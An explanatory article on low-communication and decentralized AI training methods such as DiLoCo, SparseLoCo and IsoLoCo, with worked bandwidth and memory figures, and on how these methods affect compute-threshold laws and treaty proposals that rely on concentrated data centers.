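# Decentralized AI Training and Oversight Based on Concentrated Compute

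## Why does oversight of frontier AI depend on compute being concentrated?

Decentralized AI training is the training of one AI model on hardware that many separate parties contribute, usually over the internet. In distributed training, a single company or coordinator spreads a run over several distant sites. Developers have traditionally trained frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) on thousands of specialized chips wired tightly together in one data center. Many plans for overseeing AI rely on the use of such data centers, which are huge, draw as much power as a town, and cost more than all but a very few organizations can afford. Low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo, which let distant machines work on one model while exchanging little data, raise doubts about whether oversight can rely on this concentration.

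### What goes into a training run

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the process of setting them. The developer splits a vast amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts each parameter slightly in a way that would have made those predictions better. It repeats this until the text or the budget runs out.

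Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 operations. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change costs about twice that, another 4.

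For example, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 with machines on several continents. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on about 1 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The rule leaves out some compute, such as that used in failed attempts and later fine-tuning, but it is good enough for orders of magnitude, which is how lawmakers write their thresholds.

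The usual reference point for hardware is Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs just under 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. (An H100-equivalent is the same amount of computing power in any other hardware.) One H100 running at full speed would need almost two years to perform the computation used to train INTELLECT-1. It would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that California and New York use. Developers therefore run thousands of chips at once, which creates a communication problem because the chips are all adjusting the same model and have to keep their copies of it in sync.

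In conventional training they do this several times a second. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports an explanation by Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, of why distance is a problem: every connection along the way adds a delay, long cables carry limited data, and light in optical fiber moves at only two-thirds of its full speed. Short, very fast cables inside one building avoid most of this. Compute became concentrated for this engineering reason, without any regulator asking for it.

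The resulting facilities are hard to overlook because they use so much power. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs at well above 100 megawatts, roughly what 80,000 households use, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030.

### Why overseers reach for the hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through its hardware. Developing AI requires data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so once they are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Attempts to prevent this have a poor record. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues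 argue that four of their properties make them a much better means of governing AI.

- Large concentrations of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling, and its operator needs a large building, permits and a grid connection.
- Chips are excludable. Whoever holds a chip can cut off everyone else, and two users cannot both have the same capacity at the same moment.
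- Compute is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each type runs, which is more than anyone can do with the talent of a research team.
- The suppliers are few. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and as of 2023 Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center GPUs, the type of chip in question.

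The concentration of compute matters for oversight because a model's capability depends on the compute used to train it. The compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months from 2010 to the early 2020s, and performance improved fairly predictably with it. An overseer who knows where the large clusters are therefore knows roughly who could build a frontier model.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several limits to oversight based on compute. An operator might hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and locating the building does not reveal which model is being trained there. Some narrow but dangerous models need so little compute that this oversight would miss them. Controls on compute can also threaten privacy or give too much power to whoever runs them. In a footnote, they add that detection might become harder if training across many data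 centers or on lower-quality hardware became more viable.

That footnote concerns only one of the four properties. Compute is concentrated physically, because chips sit together in large buildings, and it is also concentrated in ownership and supply. Low-communication training reduces the need for chips to be in one place. It doesn't change TSMC's position or the price of an H100, and Kryś and colleagues stress that it changes how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need. Counting compute does get harder in one respect, because someone has to add up the contributions from all the sites and know that they belong to the same run.

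### Rules about models and rules about clusters

Compute thresholds come in two kinds. A training compute threshold is based on the total number of operations used to train a model, wherever they took place. A cluster threshold is based on how much computing power someone has connected together, measured in operations per second or number of chips, regardless of how they use it.

Current laws use thresholds on training compute. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. The 2026 amendments kept this presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold as technology advances. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must notify the Commission and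 take steps to keep the model safe and secure. Open-source models are not exempt, which matters for decentralized training because contributors usually intend to release the result openly. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps the Commission decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all.

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. On the day enforcement began, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

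California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Any developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The National Law Review expects the law's scope to change over time because a state agency must review the definitions every year.

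New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and is not yet in force. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, checked in November 2026, still gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. The bill text from the New York State Senate defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", and a prosecutor might try to apply those words to a network of contributors. However, the act's civil penalties are aimed at large frontier developers, and a volunteer network is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue. Even if such a network passed 10^26 operations, it would probably have only the lighter duties in both states.

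None of these three laws depends on where the chips are, so a run over fifty sites counts the same as a run in one building. The difficulty for regulators is knowing that the run happened. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that existing rules rely on developers reporting their own compute, and that no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking the figures. In practice, the backstop is that big data centers are visible, so a regulator at least knows whom to ask if a company with 50,000 chips reports no large training run.

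Cluster thresholds apply to hardware directly. The main American example was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump's administration revoked in January 2025. According to Ansari, it imposed reporting requirements for clusters above 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at theoretical full speed. The networking condition made sense when everybody assumed that serious training needed fast links, but it meant that no number of machines on ordinary internet connections would have formed a reportable cluster.

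*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much stricter proposal that uses both kinds of threshold. It drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers such AI likely to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Models that already exist could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. No government has adopted any part of the proposal, and Scher and colleagues say the political will is missing.

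States would have 120 days to register the chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move them into declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. The threshold is based on the training limits. At 8-bit precision (which roughly doubles an H100's speed) and with the chips doing useful work half the time, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins. A cluster small enough to go unregistered could therefore reach the monitored range but would struggle to reach the banned one.

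The same assumptions give a feel for all the thresholds at once. They are optimistic, and real runs usually need more hardware than this.

| Training compute | Where the line applies | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Treaty draft of Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring | just over 1 |
| 10^23 FLOP | EU: indicator of a general-purpose model | about 12 |
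| 10^24 FLOP | Treaty draft: ban on new runs | about 120 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU: presumption of systemic risk | about 1,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York: frontier model | about 12,000 |

The treaty draft covers amounts of hardware that would fit in a few server racks, whereas existing laws cover industrial quantities. At the scale of a few racks, the assumption that hardware is visible is already doubtful. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

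The treaty was also written with distributed training in mind. Its definition of a cluster covers chips in one place, chips joined by links above 25 gigabits per second, and any chips "networked to perform workloads together". Its cap on total chip memory is meant partly to hinder illicit distributed runs. A set of small nodes training one model over slow links would therefore count as one cluster under the treaty, though the American order would not have covered it, but someone would still have to discover that the nodes were connected.

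### Why one run outside the regime would matter

When a regulator enforcing a transparency law misses a training run, it finds out late, imposes a fine and perhaps tightens the rules, as with any other violation. A missed run is much more serious under a consolidation regime, which confines frontier AI development to one or a few supervised projects so that developers stop racing each other and somebody can halt the work if it turns dangerous. A joint international project is one version, and Sastry and colleagues include a collaborative "AI megaproject" among the options that control over compute could support. The treaty draft goes further and stops frontier training for everyone, though it mentions that a globally monitored project might come later.

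Supporters of such a regime worry about a breakout, in which some party tries to build superintelligence before the others can stop it. Scher and colleagues write that this "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They compare the regime with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably limited the number of nuclear powers. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons, and the world has survived. If a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, the same rate of failure would be fatal. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total.

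Trust is also a problem, because each side in such a deal gives up a lead or a chance to catch up. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. If a hidden training run were technically easy, that suspicion alone might break up the agreement, even if no breakout succeeded.

The strength of this argument depends mostly on whether superintelligence is near and whether developers could lose control of it. Someone who doubts either has little reason to treat one unsupervised run as a catastrophe, and will look harder at the plan's drawbacks. Scher and colleagues admit several, including that their plan gives up benefits of AI and creates some openings for authoritarian abuse. Kryś and colleagues, who take no side on whether decentralizing AI is good or bad, note that it could also counter a harmful concentration of power. A consolidation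 regime could therefore lose support because it concentrates compute, even though its oversight depends on that concentration.

The amount of compute an outside training run needs before it matters for oversight falls each year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three annually. At that rate, what takes 10^26 FLOP today would take under 4 × 10^24 in three years. A pool of scattered machines that is far behind the frontier now might then match today's frontier capabilities after a delay. This is why the draft restricts research on algorithms as well as hardware, which its drafters call controversial and "normally a bad idea". A delay of several years may be acceptable for a regime that only has to keep the supervised projects in the lead, but not for one meant to keep a certain level of capability from existing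 anywhere.

### Who would scatter a run, and why

Kryś and colleagues propose a distinction between distributed and decentralized training, which are often confused. In distributed training, a central entity coordinates a run across physically distant pools of compute. In decentralized training, a community provides the compute and there is no central coordinator. They sort examples by the number of contributing parties and locations. xAI trained Grok 3 alone in one place, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 alone across several data centers, and INTELLECT-1 had many contributors in many places.

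The second definition is a little too strict to fit its own example, since Prime Intellect organized the INTELLECT-1 run, and Kryś and colleagues grant that no training protocol had become fully decentralized by mid-2025. Classifying training by who supplies the hardware is more workable. Training is distributed if one company supplies the hardware or one coordinator controls all of it, and decentralized if many independent parties supply it, even when a startup writes the software and manages the schedule.

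The Transformer article uses "decentralized" to describe companies that link their own data centers. Its reassurance is sound for this kind of training because there are few companies to oversee. The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough data center capacity to train a frontier model, even across several locations. The same reassurance does not extend to training by thousands of volunteers.

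In one form of decentralized training, a large company links its own sites, mostly because several medium-sized grid connections are easier to get than one enormous one. This spreads its compute geographically but leaves ownership as concentrated as before. The company can afford dedicated fiber between sites, its chip purchases leave records, and regulators already know about it.

Another case is an open network of volunteers or paid contributors. Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that startups in this field, including Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had together raised about $145 million, a tiny sum compared with the budgets of the leading labs. The startups say they want to give people outside the big companies a share in building and owning AI. Such a network has to advertise its training runs to attract contributors, so overseers will generally know that a run exists. But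 they may have no one to hold responsible for it and no single place to shut it down.

Another kind of actor is an organization or state that wants to avoid the rules. Kryś and colleagues describe "compute structuring", in which a developer splits one training run into smaller jobs at different cloud providers so that no provider sees the whole run. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. Scher and colleagues also consider governments that stay outside a treaty, or that sign it and run a covert project. Such an actor needs everything a large run requires and must also keep the run secret.

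Evidence about one kind of decentralized training only partly applies to the others. A large company's training run across two states over private fiber is little guide to what volunteers can do with home connections. An open network that completes a run publicly shows that the method works over the internet, but it had no reason to hide, so its success doesn't show whether an evader could assemble the same hardware unnoticed.

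## How does DiLoCo let distant machines train one model?

An open network of contributors has to use ordinary internet connections, which are too slow for data parallelism, the usual way of sharing a training run among machines. In data parallelism, each machine or group of machines holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and works on its own part of every batch of text. From that part it computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter, giving the direction and size of the change that would have improved the predictions. The replicas average their gradients over the network and all make the same update before starting the next batch. This keeps them identical, so the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch. But every replica has to send and receive a list with as many numbers as the model has parameters at every step.

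Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) includes a calculation for a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, which makes roughly 235,000 updates. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits per second. With 32 bits per number, and a factor of 2 for sending and receiving, one exchange of gradients takes

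2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds ≈ 8 days

and 235,000 of them take about 5,000 years. To get each exchange done in ten minutes on the same connection, the model could have at most about 600 million parameters.

So the replicas must communicate less often, send less data each time, or preferably do both. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) has them communicate less often, and its successors also reduce the data sent each time.

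### Training alone, then merging

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of exchanging less often back to 1993 and notes that researchers have reinvented it several times since. One of its names is local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the basic training rule of moving every weight a small step against its gradient. In local SGD, each replica trains alone for several steps, then the replicas average their weights and start again from the average. A version called federated averaging appeared in 2017 as a way to train models on people's phones without collecting their private data.

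For a long time this didn't look like a way to train large models. Most researchers had the replicas exchange every 20 steps or fewer, and a large 2021 study of image recognition concluded that local SGD ran into trouble at scale. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, got it to work for language models with hundreds of steps between exchanges. All of them worked at Google DeepMind. One round of their method goes as follows, with θ for the shared weights, k for the number of replicas and H for the number of steps each one takes alone:

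1. Every replica i copies the shared weights: θ_i = θ.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own share of the data. It uses AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, which adapts the step size for each parameter.
3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference, Δ_i = θ − θ_i, is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_k) / k.
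5. All replicas apply the same outer step, using a rule called Nesterov momentum. They update a running total, m ← βm + Δ, and then the shared weights, θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm).

Only step 4 uses the network. Douillard and colleagues set α, the outer learning rate, to 0.7 and β, the momentum, to 0.9.

Suppose one weight starts a round at 1.00 and two replicas finish at 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so plain averaging would put the shared weight at 0.92. In the first round of DiLoCo, the momentum m is also 0.08, so the weight moves by 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08) ≈ 0.106 and lands at 0.894, slightly further than either replica went. If the replicas keep moving the weight in the same direction over many rounds, m grows until each outer step is seven times the average pseudo-gradient, while moves in different directions mostly cancel.

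In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a 512-million-parameter model with and without outer momentum and compared the loss, the standard measure of a language model's prediction error. Without it, the loss rose from 2.760 to 2.868, a large gap by the standards of this field. The theoretical support is weaker than the experimental results. As Charles and colleagues point out, the averaged pseudo-gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, so the case for treating it as one rests on experiments.

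### What the 2023 experiments found

The models in those first experiments had 60, 150 and 400 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the leading models of 2023. In the main test, a 150-million-parameter model trained in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then for another 64,000 steps on eight replicas with H = 500, so the replicas exchanged updates only 128 times. Douillard and colleagues reported perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

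| Method for the last 64,000 steps | Compute | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica, ordinary batch | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batch 8 times as large | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas, exchange every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than data parallelism for the same compute and time, with 500 times less communication. In the last row, one replica that used the same total compute as DiLoCo but ran for eight times as many steps reached a better result, though it took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore trades compute efficiency for speed, which Douillard and colleagues list among its limitations.

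Several other tests bear on whether the method could work outside a company's own network. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut communication to a twentieth and increased perplexity by only 2.9 percent. When the researchers randomly dropped half of the pseudo-gradients, as an unreliable network might, perplexity rose by 2.1 percent. When they added or removed replicas during the run, the final quality depended on the total compute and hardly at all on when that compute was available. It also made little difference whether the replicas trained on similar or quite different text.

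DiLoCo assumes that all replicas run at the same speed, which suits volunteers badly because everyone has to wait for the slowest machine. Decoupled DiLoCo, a 2026 variant, relaxes this assumption. The other obvious gap was model size. Prime Intellect narrowed it within about a year, first with an open reimplementation called OpenDiLoCo and then with INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model.

With H = 500, the 671-billion-parameter run from Epoch AI's example needs about 470 exchanges instead of 235,000. At 8 days each, those exchanges would still take almost 11 years. Charles and colleagues used simulations to estimate how fast the links between sites must be for the chips to spend at least half their time computing.

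| Model | Exchange at every step | DiLoCo, H = 100 | DiLoCo, H = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters (Llama 3) | 126.5 Gbit/s | 2.0 Gbit/s | 0.7 Gbit/s |
| 671 billion parameters (DeepSeek-V3) | 323.8 Gbit/s | 4.3 Gbit/s | 1.7 Gbit/s |

A company can easily rent 2 gigabits per second between two data centers, which is far below the 100 gigabits in the revoked American reporting rule. But even the table's lowest figure for the larger model is 28 times what the 60-megabit home connection can upload.

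### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo makes exchanges rare, but each one is as large as before, and the replicas sit idle until it finishes. The network sits unused for long periods, then has to carry the whole model at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) introduced three changes to the method.

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of three layers each, and the replicas exchange one fragment at a time on a staggered schedule. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, the replicas exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment is still exchanged every 100 steps, so total traffic is unchanged, but peak traffic is lower. A 24-layer model has eight fragments, so its peak falls by a factor of eight.

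The replicas can also keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the merged version arrives, each replica has updated its own copy, so it blends the two, for instance half and half. The merged version is slightly out of date by then, but with delays of up to 10 inner steps, the loss rose by less than 0.2 percent.

The final change was to have the replicas send each value of the pseudo-gradient in 4 bits instead of the usual 16 or 32, with one bit for the sign and three for the rough magnitude. The software then adds the received values at full precision. Tests on models of up to a billion parameters showed no loss of quality from this.

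In the main test of all three changes together, Douillard and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 250 billion tokens with H = 100. It reached the same loss as data parallelism, 2.45, while the sites exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418, a 400-fold reduction. They estimated that the run would take 8.75 hours over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, compared with 1,097 hours for data parallelism. Both would take 6.75 hours with unlimited bandwidth. They call this a step towards a "distributed free lunch", but the test had only two replicas, and the number of replicas matters a great deal.

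Two papers from 2026 try to run the whole exchange during training, so that machines never stop computing to wait for slow links. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) keeps two sets of weights on every replica and trains one while the pseudo-gradients of the other are in transit. This avoids applying out-of-date updates. In tests with up to 16 replicas and half a billion parameters, it gave a lower loss than earlier variants that overlap the exchange with a full round of training.

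*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on fragility. In the standard way of averaging over a network, the slowest link limits the speed of the whole exchange, and one broken link can abort it for every machine. The paper's method requires the replicas to agree only approximately. A full average of the weights runs in the background during the next inner steps, and before each outer step a replica can also average its pseudo-gradient with that of one random partner. One round of this pairing roughly halves the squared distance between the replicas and their true average. If an exchange fails, the replicas agree slightly less closely, but training continues. In tests on models of around a billion parameters, training progress was comparable to or nearly the same as DiLoCo's, and the chips spent much more of their time computing.

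### SparseLoCo and the 146-fold compression

Streaming DiLoCo still sends a number for every parameter. Most of those numbers are close to zero, so another way to send less data is to send only the largest ones, a method called top-k selection. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues found that this worked significantly worse than using shorter numbers. Sarfi and colleagues, most of them at the startup Covenant AI or the Mila institute in Montreal, also got poor results when they added top-k selection to DiLoCo without other changes. They suspect the cause is the outer momentum, which preserves the directions of the few large values sent and so lets them dominate later updates.

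Their method, SparseLoCo, therefore drops the outer momentum. Each replica keeps a private record e of everything it has not yet sent, and after H inner steps it does the following:

- add the new pseudo-gradient to the record: e ← βe + Δ_i, with β = 0.95
- pick the k largest values and round them to 2 bits: S_i = Q(Top-k(e))
- send S_i, and subtract it from the record: e ← e − S_i

The replicas then average what they have received and update the shared weights, θ ← θ − α × (average of all S_i). Engineers call e, the record of unsent changes, error feedback. If a parameter needs a small change in the same direction every round, the change builds up in e until it is among the largest values, and then the replica sends it. Older unsent changes gradually fade because β is below 1.

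Error feedback is a standard remedy for information lost in compression. Sarfi and colleagues noticed that it can also replace the momentum, since both are running totals of past pseudo-gradients. To test this, they ran DiLoCo with a separate momentum total on each replica and deleted its largest entries after every round, much as top-k selection would. The loss was 2.761, nearly the same as standard DiLoCo's 2.760.

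They compared the methods on a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas and H = 15:

| Method | Share of values sent | Exchanges | Size of each | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 100% | 2,445 | 1.02 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 163 | 512 MB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 163 | 17 MB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 163 | 5 MB | 2.79 |

When SparseLoCo sent only 3.12 percent of the values, it nearly matched data parallelism while sending almost 900 times less data in total, and it beat DiLoCo, which sends everything. Sarfi and colleagues think that concentrating on the most important values may reduce interference between the replicas' updates. Sending a random 3.12 percent instead raised the loss to 2.98. Rounding the values to 2 bits did not measurably affect the loss, but at 1 bit training broke down, with a loss of 4.79. The advantage over DiLoCo shrinks in larger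 models. With 2 billion parameters, 16 replicas and H = 50, the losses were 2.34 for data parallelism, 2.36 for SparseLoCo and 2.37 for DiLoCo.

The largest model that anyone has trained with SparseLoCo is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model built over the internet with outside contributors. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report compressing each exchange by a factor of more than 146, and it is easy to see where the number comes from. The software cuts every weight matrix into blocks of 64 × 64 = 4,096 values and keeps the 64 largest in each block. A value takes 2 bits. The receiver also needs to know where in the block it belongs, which takes another 12 bits because 2^12 = 4,096. So

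- uncompressed block: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits
- compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits
- ratio: 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

Most of the compressed message consists of addresses. In theory, 7.36 bits per address would be enough, which would raise the compression ratio to about 219, but Lidin and colleagues found that an encoding close to this limit added too much overhead. The ratio would be 73 if the baseline were 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Combined with exchanging only every 30 steps, the compression reduces what a replica uploads by a factor of about 4,400 compared with sending 32-bit gradients at every step.

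For a model with 72 billion parameters, each replica's upload shrinks from 288 gigabytes to about 2, which cuts the upload time on a 60-megabit connection from almost 11 hours to under 5 minutes. For the 671-billion-parameter model, each upload would be about 18 gigabytes and take about 41 minutes. With H = 500 and 470 exchanges, the total upload time would fall from 5,000 years to two weeks.

That last figure is only a calculation, since nobody has tested such strong compression with such long gaps on a model of that size. Sarfi and colleagues went up to H = 250, but on far smaller models. The figure also excludes downloads. Every replica picks different values to send, so in Covenant-72B each one downloads the selections of all the others, and incoming traffic grows with the number of replicas. Still, bandwidth no longer seems to rule out large runs over the internet, and Epoch AI came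 to the same conclusion at the end of 2025.

### What is lost as replicas multiply

A network of volunteers would presumably use thousands of replicas, and DiLoCo performs poorly with large numbers of them. The 2023 experiments partly obscured this because each additional replica processed its own full batch of data. As a result, 64 replicas used eight times as much compute as eight did, yet perplexity only fell from 15.02 to 14.96. A fair test keeps total compute fixed and divides it among the replicas.

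Charles and colleagues at Google ran that test systematically. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight replicas and H = 30. Each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the researchers tuned the learning rates and batch size separately for every combination. With eight replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9 percent higher than that of data parallelism for the smallest model and 1.1 percent higher for the largest. With two replicas, it was 0.7 percent higher for the smallest model and 0.1 percent lower for the largest.

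So the penalty shrinks as models grow, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use DiLoCo at scale. The researchers then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with settings predicted from the smaller ones. Two replicas again did slightly better than data parallelism. With four, however, the gap stayed at about 0.3 percent from 2.4 billion to 10 billion parameters instead of closing further, and the researchers didn't try eight on the 4 and 10 billion parameter models. The success with two replicas also comes partly from the outer momentum, which helps even a single replica training alone.

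Charles and colleagues summarize their results in a formula for the loss L, with N for the number of parameters and M for the number of replicas:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Doubling the model's size lowers the loss by 6.6 percent, and doubling the number of replicas raises it by 0.8 percent. Offsetting even a small increase in loss takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates from the same data that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so a developer needs 1.5 times as much to compensate. If each further eightfold increase in replicas multiplied the required compute by 1.5 again, 10,000 replicas would need about 6 times the compute of a centralized run. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and newer evidence suggests that it is too optimistic.

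That evidence comes from *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), which tested up to 128 replicas with total compute held fixed. The paper also introduces and tests IsoLoCo, a DiLoCo variant that borrows from research on merging, the practice of combining several separately fine-tuned models into one. When models are merged, their changes interfere with each other, and the interference gets worse as the number of models grows. DiLoCo's outer step is the same kind of merge, repeated hundreds of times.

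IsoLoCo changes the averaged pseudo-gradient before the outer step. For each weight matrix, it splits the average into independent directions, each with a strength (a singular value decomposition, Δ = UΣVᵀ), then sets all the strengths to their mean. Most of the benefit comes from weakening the few strongest directions, which would otherwise dominate the update.

The table gives the change in loss compared with ordinary data parallelism, calculated from the losses that Horoi and colleagues report for H = 30:

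| Replicas | DiLoCo, 178M parameters | IsoLoCo, 178M | DiLoCo, 512M | IsoLoCo, 512M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.4% | +0.3% | +1.6% | −0.9% |
| 32 | +6.8% | +3.9% | +5.1% | +1.6% |
| 64 | +10.9% | +6.3% | +8.7% | +3.2% |
| 128 | +16.5% | +9.7% | not tested | not tested |

A loss 16.5 percent higher is a large penalty. In Charles and colleagues' ordinary runs, the loss differed by 18 percent between a model of 35 million parameters and one of 180 million. The slope of their formula implies that a 16.5 percent increase is equivalent to cutting the compute by a factor of about 20, whereas Epoch AI's rule implies a factor of less than 3 for 128 replicas. The formula fits the new data well at eight replicas but badly at 128, where it predicts a loss about 6 percent above that of a single replica and Horoi and colleagues measured 17 percent. It is therefore not a reliable way to predict results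 with thousands of replicas.

A large run might fare better than these small ones. The penalty is lower at 512 million parameters than at 178 million, in line with the earlier results. The small runs also used tiny batches. Each batch for the smaller model contained about 524,000 tokens, so each of the 128 replicas processed only about 4,100 tokens per step, or two passages of text. With a batch of 63 million tokens, as in the DeepSeek example, each replica would process almost 500,000. Horoi and colleagues didn't train any model above 1 billion parameters, and they used only eight replicas at that size, so it is unclear how much of the penalty the small batches explain.

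Better algorithms help, but none has removed the problem. With 32 replicas and H = 50, Sarfi and colleagues found that SparseLoCo's loss was 7 percent above data parallelism's at the best setting, compared with 9 percent for DiLoCo. With 32 or 64 replicas, IsoLoCo removes about two thirds of the penalty in the larger model, but its inventors haven't yet tried it with the strong compression that an internet run would need. For now, anyone planning a run has good reason to prefer a few dozen powerful nodes to thousands of weak ones. That also helps overseers, because powerful nodes are easier to notice and have fewer owners.

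### Each replica must hold the whole model

Memory pushes in the same direction. In DiLoCo and all the variants above, every replica holds the complete model, together with everything the optimizer needs to train it. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, gives the usual figure of 16 bytes per parameter for training with an Adam-type optimizer in mixed precision:

- 2 bytes for the weight in the 16-bit form used for most calculations
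- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more exact 32-bit master copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for the two running averages that the optimizer keeps for each parameter

At 16 bytes per parameter, 72 billion parameters take up about 1.15 terabytes, and 405 billion take up about 6.5 terabytes. Nvidia's B200, which is newer than the H100, has about 199 gigabytes (185 gibibytes) of usable memory.

| Parameters | Memory for one replica | B200 chips needed to hold it |
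|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.16 TB | 1 |
| 72 billion | 1.15 TB | 6 |
| 405 billion | 6.5 TB | 33 |
| 671 billion | 10.7 TB | 55 |

These are minimums, because the 16 bytes don't include the intermediate results of the calculation, which also use a lot of memory. Covenant-72B required at least eight B200s per replica, compared with six in the table.

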